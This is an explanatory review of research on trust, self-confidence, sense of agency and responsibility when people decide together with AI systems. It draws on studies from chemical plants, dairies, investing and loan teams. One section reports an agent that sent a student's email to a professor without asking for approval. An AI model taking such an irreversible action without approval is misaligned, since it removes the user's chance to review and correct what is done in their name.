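Operators' enjoyment of a system and their trust in its advice don't always change together. If the plant adds a box where the operator can change the recommended cut, she may enjoy using the system more but trust its advice less, because she now notices how often she disagrees with it.

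### Trust and reliance

The National Academies committee follows a 2004 review by Lee and See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. In Lee and See's account, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and the demands of the task affect whether the person acts on it.

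An operator dealing with alarms on three units may accept the AI's recommendation to cut the feed, even though she doubts it, because she has no time to check. This can be the right decision. The committee quotes an argument that people may sensibly rely on an AI that does a task worse than they would if this lets them attend to something more important. On a quiet shift, the same operator may trust the AI a good deal and still reject its advice because she trusts her own reading of the temperature more.

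Questionnaires and system logs therefore produce different results. The participants in the vignette study described earlier, for example, often accepted incorrect advice despite trusting it less. Researchers using only one of these measures would have missed this mismatch. The committee notes that many studies define trust as reliance or compliance, which makes it impossible to detect a difference between trust and behavior.

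### Trust that is right only on average

A person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be badly calibrated for one type of case. Suppose 800 of the plant's 1,000 recommendations come during steady running and 200 during start-up, when temperatures change quickly. The AI is right in 776 of the first group and 124 of the second, or 900 in total. An operator who expects it to be right 90% of the time has the average right. But she trusts it a little too little in steady running, where it is right 97% of the time, and far too much during start-up, where it is right 62% of the time.

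If the operator's own judgement is right 75% of the time during start-up, she should use it then and accept the AI's advice the rest of the time. The plant would get 150 correct decisions during start-up and 776 at other times, for a total of 926, compared with 900 if she always accepted the advice. A survey asking her how reliable the system is would not reveal the problem, because "90%" is the correct answer.

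Knowing where the AI is weak helps only if the operator can do better there. The committee reports conflicting results on whether calibration improves performance. Work it cites by Zhang and others suggests this is because calibration makes no difference when a person and a machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the AI and the operator are both right only 62% of the time during start-up, she gains nothing by switching to her own judgement.

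### Advice and action from the same agent

People's trust in a system also depends on what it is about to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a software agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5. The table gives their average ratings for how well the agent had succeeded, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

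| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers and recommend one | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

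Trust was highest for the internship recommendation, which a student could decline, although three other tasks scored almost as high. Trust was lower for the email, and the students strongly wanted the right to approve what the agent did. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview.

Lee and See's definition helps explain the difference. A student who can decline a recommendation is not very vulnerable to a bad one, so she can rate it highly at little risk. She cannot take back an email once it has reached her professor. The importance of the task alone does not explain the result, because submitting the wrong assignment could have been worse than sending a clumsy email. For the assignment, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything.

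Pochampally and colleagues describe the students' reaction as "delegation regret", or regret that an agent acted without permission even though it acted competently. But the students also gave the email the lowest rating for success, so part of the fall in trust may reflect doubts about the message itself. Unlike the other tasks, the email was irreversible, reached another person and could embarrass the sender, and the study can't show which of these differences mattered most.

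The sample was small, and all the students studied computer science at one university. They did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account, and answered only one question about each attitude. The version of OpenClaw they used also sent emails without showing a draft first, so the students were partly reacting to that design. Trust might have dropped much less if the agent had always shown a draft.

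### Confidence in one's own judgement

Whether people follow advice depends heavily on how sure they were beforehand. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people in the UK to predict whether companies' share prices would rise or fall over three days. For each of 20 companies, participants read a short summary of a call between its managers and financial analysts. They then answered on a slider from −100 (a fall) to 100 (a rise), and the researchers measured self-confidence by the answer's distance from zero. Next, participants saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer.

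When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 23.2% of the time if their confidence had been above the median, and 42.3% of the time if it had been below. The researchers also varied what participants read about the AI's accuracy.

| Participant's self-confidence | Switched when the stated accuracy was 51% | Switched when it was 80% |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |

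Unsure participants were more likely to follow an AI that was barely better than a coin toss than confident participants were to follow one that was supposedly right 80% of the time. The difference in how often unsure participants followed the two AIs could be due to chance.

In Takayanagi and colleagues' simple model of this behaviour, a person keeps her own answer if her confidence meets a threshold and otherwise takes the AI's. When she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so she should follow whichever is more likely to be right. The threshold should therefore rise with the AI's accuracy. Confident participants behaved roughly in this way, but unsure ones hardly adjusted.

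Unsure participants were no better at picking out good advice. They accepted 41.2% of the AI's correct predictions and 43.2% of its wrong ones. Confident participants accepted 27.9% of the correct predictions and 20.9% of the wrong ones, so they missed more good advice but were somewhat selective.

The researchers also estimate that controlling people's self-confidence could bring gains of 47.6% and 51.6%, but this comes from a scenario analysis, and they did not test any way of changing confidence. Unsure participants accepted correct advice 47.6% more often than confident ones (41.2% against 27.9%), and confident participants accepted wrong advice 51.6% less often than unsure ones (20.9% against 43.2%). Both figures describe how often people switched, not how many final decisions were right. To achieve both gains, a system would have to lower people's confidence whenever the AI was right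 and raise it whenever the AI was wrong, and a system that could tell the difference could simply give them the right answer.

In the same experiment, the researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary, all with the same facts. Participants had more self-confidence after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one. The researchers see tone as a possible way to steer confidence. In a workplace, using tone this way would influence an operator's decision without giving her a better reason for it.

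Telling people how good their own decisions are seems a better approach. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of research in the journal *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Dargnies and others with 754 managers, who could delegate hiring decisions to an algorithm. Feedback on the managers' hiring performance raised delegation from 34% to 50%, apparently because many had overestimated themselves.

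### Trust in an adviser whom the AI corrects

Operators who keep the final decision also have to maintain the trust of the people they serve. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied what happens when an AI visibly corrects a human expert. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with the help of an academic adviser. In half the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from an AI that monitored the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

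The errors still reduced trust in the adviser. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the adviser again.

| Who or what found the mistake | Willingness to return without an error | Willingness to return after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, when the adviser asked it to check | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Trust in the AI did not change significantly, even though the AI had caught the mistake. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three questions. The adviser seemed to lose less trust when the AI was involved, but the three arrangements did not differ reliably, so this pattern could be chance.

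Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction shows people both that the process can recover from a mistake and that the adviser needed correcting. An adviser may therefore be reluctant to ask for a check in front of a client, even if it would improve her advice. The experiment did not test this, because the participants only received advice. The AI was right every time it intervened, and participants met the adviser only once, so a client who had seen the AI make mistakes or had known the adviser for years might react differently.

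### Investors who kept the final decision

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) gives a more encouraging picture of people who keep control. It examines French savers' use of a robo-adviser, an automated financial advice service that a large asset manager introduced into employee savings plans in 2017. The service asked investors about their finances and attitude to risk, then recommended a mix of funds. If an investor's portfolio later moved too far from that mix, the service emailed her proposed trades to restore it, which she could accept or ignore.

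Investors who signed up paid more attention to their savings. They logged in about 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of one login. Excluding the month in which investors joined made the increase smaller but did not eliminate it. The comparison group was people who had begun to sign up and then declined.

The researchers also calculated what the investors would have earned if the service had made every recommended trade immediately. From September 2017 to June 2021, the investors' average cumulative return was 12.61%, and it would have been 12.85% under automatic trading. Investors who declined the service but already held close to its recommended share of equities earned 7.03%. On average, keeping the final decision therefore cost investors very little compared with what they seemed to gain from the advice. The paper gives the annual cost as 0.025% in one place and 0.054%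 in another.

Keeping control cost investors little on average, even though they rebalanced their portfolios after only about 44% of alerts. When they did rebalance, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time. They responded to only 22.5% of alerts when share prices fell sharply in late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. The cost also varied widely between investors. For the 5% who lost the most by keeping control, automatic trading would have raised returns by at least 2.9 percentage points a year, while some investors did better than they would have with automatic trading.

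Ignoring advice about a savings plan is relatively safe, because a delay of a few weeks usually costs little and can even turn out well. The operator of an overheating reactor could not use the same reasoning to ignore more than half of the warnings.

The study also can't show that control itself made the investors attentive, because it had no group with a fully automatic version of the service. The alerts seem to explain much of their attention, since trades that the service had not prompted did not increase significantly. The investors had chosen to sign up, so they may have differed from those who declined in ways the researchers could not measure. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the data. The study recorded logins and trades but not feelings, so it is evidence that people can stay involved when they keep the final decision, but not that they trusted the service more.

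### The sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an outcome the "sense of agency." It is separate from both causal responsibility and trust. For example, a reactor operator can trust the AI completely and still feel that the AI, not she, is running the reactor.

A person's sense of agency can be stronger or weaker than her causal responsibility. In an approval design, the operator presses "Execute" and sees the feed drop, so she may feel that she reduced it, even if she would have approved whatever the screen displayed. In a veto design, the system makes the same reduction while she watches the countdown, and she may feel like a bystander although she could have stopped it.

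One student in the OpenClaw study had told the agent to send an email once it was written, but still thought that it should have waited for a person to review the message. The student had helped to cause the action but had no chance to read the finished text and perhaps add or remove something. The study did not measure the sense of agency, but the example suggests that giving an instruction in advance may not feel like deciding the result.

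Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that people who face too many options and too much information may hand over work to a machine, along with the feeling of responsibility for it. Their argument is theoretical, not experimental. If it is right, an operator with six screens of explanations could feel less responsible for a feed cut than one with a single clear temperature graph.

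### When feeling in control is a good guide

An operator's feeling of control is most likely to be accurate when she can soon see the effects of her actions. If she opens a cooling valve and can see within a minute whether the temperature falls, she learns how much she can do, and she also finds out if the valve sticks. Bail judges get poor feedback, so they may feel just as much in control whether or not their overrides help.

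To have real control, the operator also has to understand what she is deciding. A preview of the email would probably have given the students both the feeling of control and actual control, because the message was short and they knew what they wanted to tell the professor. A preview of a 400-line program would give the same feeling to someone who can't read code, but it wouldn't help her stop a mistake.

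Confidence that comes from keeping control is unreliable when that control does not help a person improve the result. For example, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to use a model when they could make even tiny changes to its output, though such changes could correct almost nothing. A person's involvement can also reassure the people who receive the advice. The *Management Science* overview describes a field experiment by Yang and others in which customers trusted and followed an AI's financial advice more when a human adviser was involved, although they did not seem to think the adviser had improved it. The advice was sound and the customers benefited, but the same reassurance could lead people to accept bad advice.

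People can also have more control than they feel they have. An investor who chooses how much of her savings to hold in shares largely determines how much she could lose in a crash, even if a program handles every later trade. She may still feel that the program is in charge.

An employer can test whether operators have as much control as they feel they have. At the chemical plant, a supervisor could ask operators how much control they have over the reactor, then compare their answers with how many planted errors each one stops in simulated shifts. If those who report the most control stop no more errors than the others, their answers reflect how comfortable they are with the system rather than how well they could prevent an accident.

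## Measuring how much the operator contributed to the outcome

Planted errors in a simulated shift show whether an operator can stop a bad recommendation, but not how much of what the plant does on an ordinary day comes from her rather than from the AI. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer have proposed calculating this with their Responsibility Quantification model (ResQu), which treats the operator's share as the part of the final decision that can't be predicted from the automation alone.

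### Entropy and the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, build the measure on entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain someone is about a result before seeing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. If one of two results has a 95% chance, the entropy is only about 0.29 bits, because a guess will nearly always be right. For results with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the formula is

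*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The operator's share of responsibility for the final action *Z* is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

The *Y* terms stand for the automation's measurements, its analysis of them and the action it selects, and the vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once all of these are known. In the model, that remaining uncertainty can come only from the person. The ratio is 1 if the automation's output gives no information about the action, and 0 if it determines the action. For a system that only shows a recommendation *Y*, the formula simplifies to *H*(*Z* | *Y*)/*H*(*Z*).

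Suppose the AI at the chemical plant recommends a feed cut half the time and no cut the other half, and the operator reverses 5% of each kind. The plant still cuts the feed half the time, so the final action has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who has seen the recommendation can predict the action with 95% confidence, which leaves

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is 0.29/1, or about 0.29. Other rates of reversal give the following results.

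| Share of recommendations reversed | Operator's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The operator has the same formal authority in every row. Her share is much larger than the percentage of cases in which she steps in, because the possibility of a reversal makes every decision less predictable. An operator who reverses everything is as predictable as one who reverses nothing, which explains the seemingly odd result in the last row.

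### Contribution without merit

A high share doesn't mean the operator improved anything. The three imaginary operators described earlier each overrode 150 of 1,000 recommendations, and their accuracy was 78%, 87% and 93%. If the AI recommends a cut half the time and they spread their overrides evenly between recommendations to cut and not to cut, all three have a share of 0.61, although one overrode at random. The formula counts a hunch, a slip at the end of a night shift and private information about a coolant pump the same way, since none can be predicted from the AI's output.

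A low score is also poor evidence of carelessness. An operator who checks every recommendation against the thermometers and agrees each time scores zero, and so does one who presses "Execute" without looking. Douer and Meyer set out to measure the person's unique contribution, so checks that change nothing don't raise the score.

The measure also leaves out the consequences of the action. *Z* indicates only whether the plant cut the feed, not whether the vessel overheated or the vapour burned anyone, so an investigator who wants to measure the operator's share of an injury still has to link the plant's action to that injury.

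### The share of a rational operator

The formula can describe past behaviour, and it can also predict the share a perfectly rational operator would contribute in a planned system. Douer and Meyer do this for a weapon that identifies targets and lets a person decide whether to engage them. They describe the person and the automation each by a sensitivity, *d*′, which is the distance between the average readings for targets and for other objects, measured in standard deviations. A higher *d*′ means that targets and other objects are confused less often.

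When the person and the automation have the same priorities, the person's share drops below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and it is close to zero when the automation is three times as sensitive. If the two are equally good, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate but 60–80% when both are poor, because weak automation gives a rational person little reason to change her mind.

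The share can rise again if the designers weigh errors differently from the operator. In the weapon example, large differences raise it from under 10% to 40–50%, even when the automation is three times as sensitive as the person. At the chemical plant, a developer who gave overheating far more weight than the plant does might tune the AI to recommend a cut at the slightest sign of trouble. The operator would then have to sort the necessary cuts from the unnecessary ones, so she would contribute more to the decision.

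Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may make the final decision but have almost no influence on the outcome. This follows for the average case if their assumptions hold. But their model does not include time, and the operator's share is the same whether the system needs approval to act or acts unless vetoed. The model therefore does not account for an operator who is busy with another alarm when a sixty-second veto countdown runs out.

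The calculation also assumes that abilities stay constant. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a different model for decisions in which conditions change along the way. In its test case, the person's responsibility is sensitive to changes in her ability, for instance through fatigue, an effect the paper calls a "Responsibility Cliff". A share calculated for the start of a shift may therefore be wrong by the end of it.

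### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automatic system's classification. Participants gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

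The first experiment had 60 participants. The researchers made the task hard for half of them (sensitivity *d*′ = 1) and easier for the rest (*d*′ = 2.3). Everyone worked with both a weak system (*d*′ = 1), which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one (*d*′ = 2.3), which classified 87% correctly. The second experiment gave 30 participants the hard task and two strong systems. One was overcautious and caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones.

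Participants did 50 practice trials with each system, and the researchers calculated each participant's actual share from the next 50. They also asked participants how much they had used the system, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Felt responsibility was the average of these answers, each given on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
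|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier task | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier task | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model ranked the conditions in nearly the right order, and the calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six rows. Even with a correlation that high, a calculated share can be far from the measured one. The model predicted that participants with the hard task and a matching strong system would contribute 12%, but they contributed almost four times as much.

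These participants' measured share was large, but their extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, they and the strong system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the lights. Douer and Meyer attribute this to participants overestimating their ability compared with the system's.

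Participants felt more responsible when their measured share was higher, so they had a fair idea of when they were contributing more. They seem to have inferred this mainly from how good the system looked, and less from what they had done. However, the questions were about reliance, and someone can report relying heavily on a system and still feel answerable for the result.

### A tank of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and reports a full container as empty, and an operator who trusts the alert ruins the milk.

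Each container empties about 4.8 times a day, so the factory gets roughly 3,900 true alerts for each false one, and an alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that, going from memory, they would be right 90% of the time about whether a container was empty. So even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right.

He can check by leaving the control room for 15 minutes and climbing a ladder to look inside. A needless check costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full container costs about 5,040. If he suspects a false alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing. The best policy is always to flush, so the sensor fully determines the action and the operator's calculated responsibility is zero.

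The researchers then described an accident to five people at the factory. On a busy morning, while his shift supervisor was out of the room, an operator flushed a container that the supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The factory lost 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. Another, a shift supervisor, held him fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.

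Douer and colleagues compare these ratings to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. But the raters also pointed out that the operator could have called the supervisor, who knew that the container was full, and the calculation leaves this option out. A call costs much less than a trip up the ladder, but calling about every alert would save only 0.025% of 5,040 shekels, or about 1.26 shekels per call on average. Calling would make sense only if the operator already had some reason for suspicion, which would raise the expected saving to about 11 shekels, and nothing in the story suggests that he had one.

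The study had only one rater for each job, so it can't separate the effect of the job from the rater's own views. In their quality-control experiments, Douer and Meyer found that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own once the scores were on a common scale. The raw scores for another person were higher, but they came from a differently worded question. The dairy paper nevertheless cites their work as evidence that people assign more responsibility to others.

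Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied users and observers directly, using pairs of participants in which one, the "actor", performed the task. This design suits the question better than the dairy interviews because no participant had suffered a real loss, such as lost milk. People outside a workplace can also take automation into account when judging responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, ratings of human responsibility for a legal decision fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's described role grew.

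### Measures for a single event

An average over thousands of alerts is of limited use for investigating one accident. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore propose two further measures, one for the information behind a decision and one for the choice itself.

To find the operator's share of the information, the investigator works out three probabilities: one from the system's output alone, one from what the operator observed alone, and one from both together. If *D* is the distance between two estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, her share is

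*D*(both, system alone) / [*D*(both, system alone) + *D*(both, operator alone)]

The closer the combined estimate is to the operator's own, the larger her share of the information. In the paper's worked example, adapted to the chemical plant, the AI recommends a cut, and the chance of overheating based on that recommendation alone is 72%. Based only on the operator's own reading, the chance is 1%. The AI is generally more accurate than she is, but her reading is so extreme that the combined estimate is only 8%, and her share of the information is 79%.

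The measure of reasonableness compares the expected value of what she did with that of the best available option:

reasonableness = *e*^(value of her choice) / *e*^(value of the best choice)

In the example, a correct decision is worth 10, cutting the feed needlessly is worth −10, and failing to cut it when necessary is worth −20. At an 8% risk, cutting the feed has an expected value of −8.4 and leaving it alone has one of 7.6. The operator leaves it alone and the reactor overheats, but her decision still gets the maximum score of 1. This fits the ordinary view that a person can make a good decision and be unlucky.

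Scores between the extremes are less dependable because they change with the units. Cutting the feed would score almost zero here because it is worth 16 less than the best choice. If the plant measured the same gains and losses in units ten times as large, the gap would be 1.6 and the score would be 0.20.

Both measures also depend on knowing what the operator saw and how informative it was. After an accident, she may be the only source of this information, and she has a stake in the answer. The calculation also assumes that she combined the evidence correctly, so it gives the share she should have had, which may not reflect how she actually reasoned.

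### What would have happened otherwise

Another approach is to ask whether the result would have been different if the person had acted differently. Douer and Meyer describe one such measure, which scores a person's responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for her action to make the difference. If a feed cut needs approval from two people and both refuse, each refusal would have made the difference only if the other person had agreed, so *N* is 1 and each person scores one half. An operator who is the only approver always scores 1, even if she never reads the cuts she approves, because the valve would not have moved without her click.

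Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, allow for chance. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each part of a system depends on the others and on random events. An investigator changes one action in the model, leaves the rest alone and recalculates the risk. The blameworthiness of action *a* for a bad outcome, compared with an alternative *a*′, is the amount by which it raised the probability:

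δ(*a*, *a*′) = max{0, P(outcome | *a*) − P(outcome | *a*′)}

Suppose the risk of an accident was 20% with no cut to the feed, 8% with the 5% cut the operator made and 2% with the 10% cut the AI recommended. Her blameworthiness is 0.06 compared with following the AI, and zero compared with doing nothing, because she reduced the risk. Which comparison is fair depends on what her job required of her, not on the formula.

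The blameworthiness score also depends on whose probabilities the investigator uses. If the maintenance log wrongly showed a second coolant pump as ready, a reasonable operator might have put the risk at 1% for either cut, and with those figures the operator's blameworthiness would be zero. Qi and colleagues argue for judging each party by what it should have known. They also reduce the score if the riskier action saved money or effort, but the right size of the reduction is a value judgement.

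In their own application, Qi and colleagues compare two policies instead of two choices by an operator. Under one policy, people decide every case, and under the other, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. If a person working alone would have avoided an error, Qi and colleagues assign responsibility to the AI and whoever designed the flagging. If she would have made the same error, they hold her responsible when the AI flagged the case, and hold the AI and the designer responsible when it did not.

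These rules don't deal clearly with automation bias. Suppose the AI flags a case and shows a wrong recommendation, and the person accepts it although she would have decided correctly on her own. The rules count the error as avoidable and assign responsibility to the AI and the designer of the flagging, even though the flagging worked and the person made the final decision.

### The dairy accident under each measure

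The measures give very different results for the operator who flushed the full container. The table shows these results, assuming that he remembered nothing about the container and would have seen the milk if he had climbed the ladder.

| Measure | His score | What an investigator must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu share | 0 | Stable error rates, and an operator who always takes the course with the lowest expected cost |
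| Share of the information | 0 | What he saw or remembered, and that it was independent of the sensor's reading |
| Reasonableness | 1 | The value of each possible result, in agreed units |
| 1/(*N* + 1) | 1 | Everyone's actions and their effects, with no role for chance |
| Blameworthiness, compared with checking | 0.00025 | A causal model of the factory, the risk as it stood before the accident, and a suitable alternative action |

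The supervisor and the managers came closest to the fourth row when they reasoned that the operator pressed the button and the milk would have survived if he had not. This is true but a poor basis for discipline. The factory gets about 144 of these alerts a day, and an operator who responded to a reprimand by climbing the ladder for each one would need 36 hours a day.

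## Whom people blame when a human and an AI decide together

Four of the five people who heard about the ruined milk at the dairy blamed the operator, although his calculated share of responsibility was zero. An operator can lose his job over such judgements, whatever his calculated share. Philosophers and social scientists worry both that nobody deserves blame for what a learning system does and that people will blame the nearest human for something she could not control.

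### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument relies on a common view, summarized in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, that a person's responsibility for an outcome usually depends on how much control she had over it and whether she could foresee the consequences. The developer of an ordinary program has both control and foresight because she wrote the rules it follows. A learning system's behaviour depends on its training data and may change with use, so neither its developer nor its user can predict what it will do in every case. If it causes harm that nobody could foresee or control, nobody seems to deserve the blame.

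*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gives the example of a hospital AI system that wrongly classifies an arriving patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The staff who relied on the classification may have had no way to spot the mistake, and the developers may never have imagined such a patient.

But unpredictable errors do not by themselves create a responsibility gap. People can deserve blame for not knowing what they should have known. A hospital that never tested the system on its own patients can't excuse itself by saying the particular error was unforeseeable, because it could have foreseen that there would be errors. A gap exists only if everyone involved took reasonable care and still could not have prevented the harm.

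When an AI system only recommends, a person makes the final decision, so it seems less likely that no one will be responsible for the result. But her decision makes her responsible only if she could tell good advice from bad. If she could not, blaming her means blaming someone who was not responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its human operators can absorb the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash, although a car's crumple zone protects the people inside rather than the technology.

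One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started automatically, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The backup pumps could not deliver water because workers had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

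The operators thought there was too much water in the system and switched off the backup pumps, overriding an automatic safety system. This was a serious mistake. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's organization but also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that this explanation leaves out the people who made those mistakes likely. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks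 of trouble with the clogged pipe. The operators had formal authority over the pumps but lacked the accurate information they needed to control them effectively.

Operators do not always get the blame. Elish contrasts this case with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Newspapers blamed the computer. They reported the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain.

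Elish concludes that operators are most likely to become a crumple zone soon after a highly publicized accident, before investigators have established the causes. Operators are also more likely to be blamed when the technology worked as designed, because people then look for a human failure. AI systems easily meet this condition, since a system that its developer advertises as 90% accurate is still working as designed when it gives a wrong recommendation. The operator who accepted the recommendation may then look like the only point of failure.

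The two worries are compatible, because Matthias was concerned with who deserves blame and Elish with who receives it. If nobody deserves blame for an accident at the chemical plant but the owners want to blame someone, the easiest person to blame is the operator who pressed "Execute". Elish's cases show that this can happen, but she chose famous accidents, so they can't show how common it is.

### Responsibility in a loan team

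In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments to test whom people hold responsible when they do not know who made a mistake. Participants read about a two-member team that processes bank loans, made up of either a person and an AI system or two people. All participants then learned that the bank had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. They rated from 0 to 100 how much of the responsibility belonged to one human member, who was either the participant or an employee in the story.

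| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Mistake | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | An employee's | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 602 | An employee's | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | Loans that clients could not afford | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
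| 4 | 601 | Their own | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 601 | An employee's | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |

The paper also gives the largest difference as 14.2 points, but its other statistics fit 13.2 better.

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when this meant accepting more responsibility themselves. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference. Participants were still easier on themselves than on others. In the fourth study, they gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo, a difference about as large as the increase from having an AI teammate.

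In the first study, participants with an AI teammate took more responsibility but still gave themselves slightly less than half. People also disagreed much more about teams with an AI. For the falsified information, the standard deviation of the scores was 10.8 points with two human teammates and 22.7 with a human and an AI. Most people apparently split responsibility about evenly between two employees, but some of those who read about an AI probably held it mainly responsible.

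Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people consider an AI less responsible than a person because they see it as less free to choose. In the second study, they also asked participants how much autonomy each teammate had, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on responsibility worked through autonomy. Having an AI teammate raised the human's autonomy score by 17.6 points, and each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.30 more points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, or 44% of the total effect of 12.2. The other 6.8 points remain unexplained.

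This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the AI's autonomy would provide. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have decided that the human was responsible and then justified that judgment by describing her as freer. The researchers also tested two other explanations. An AI teammate did not make people feel that their self-worth was threatened. Participants thought that an AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this difference did not explain the effect.

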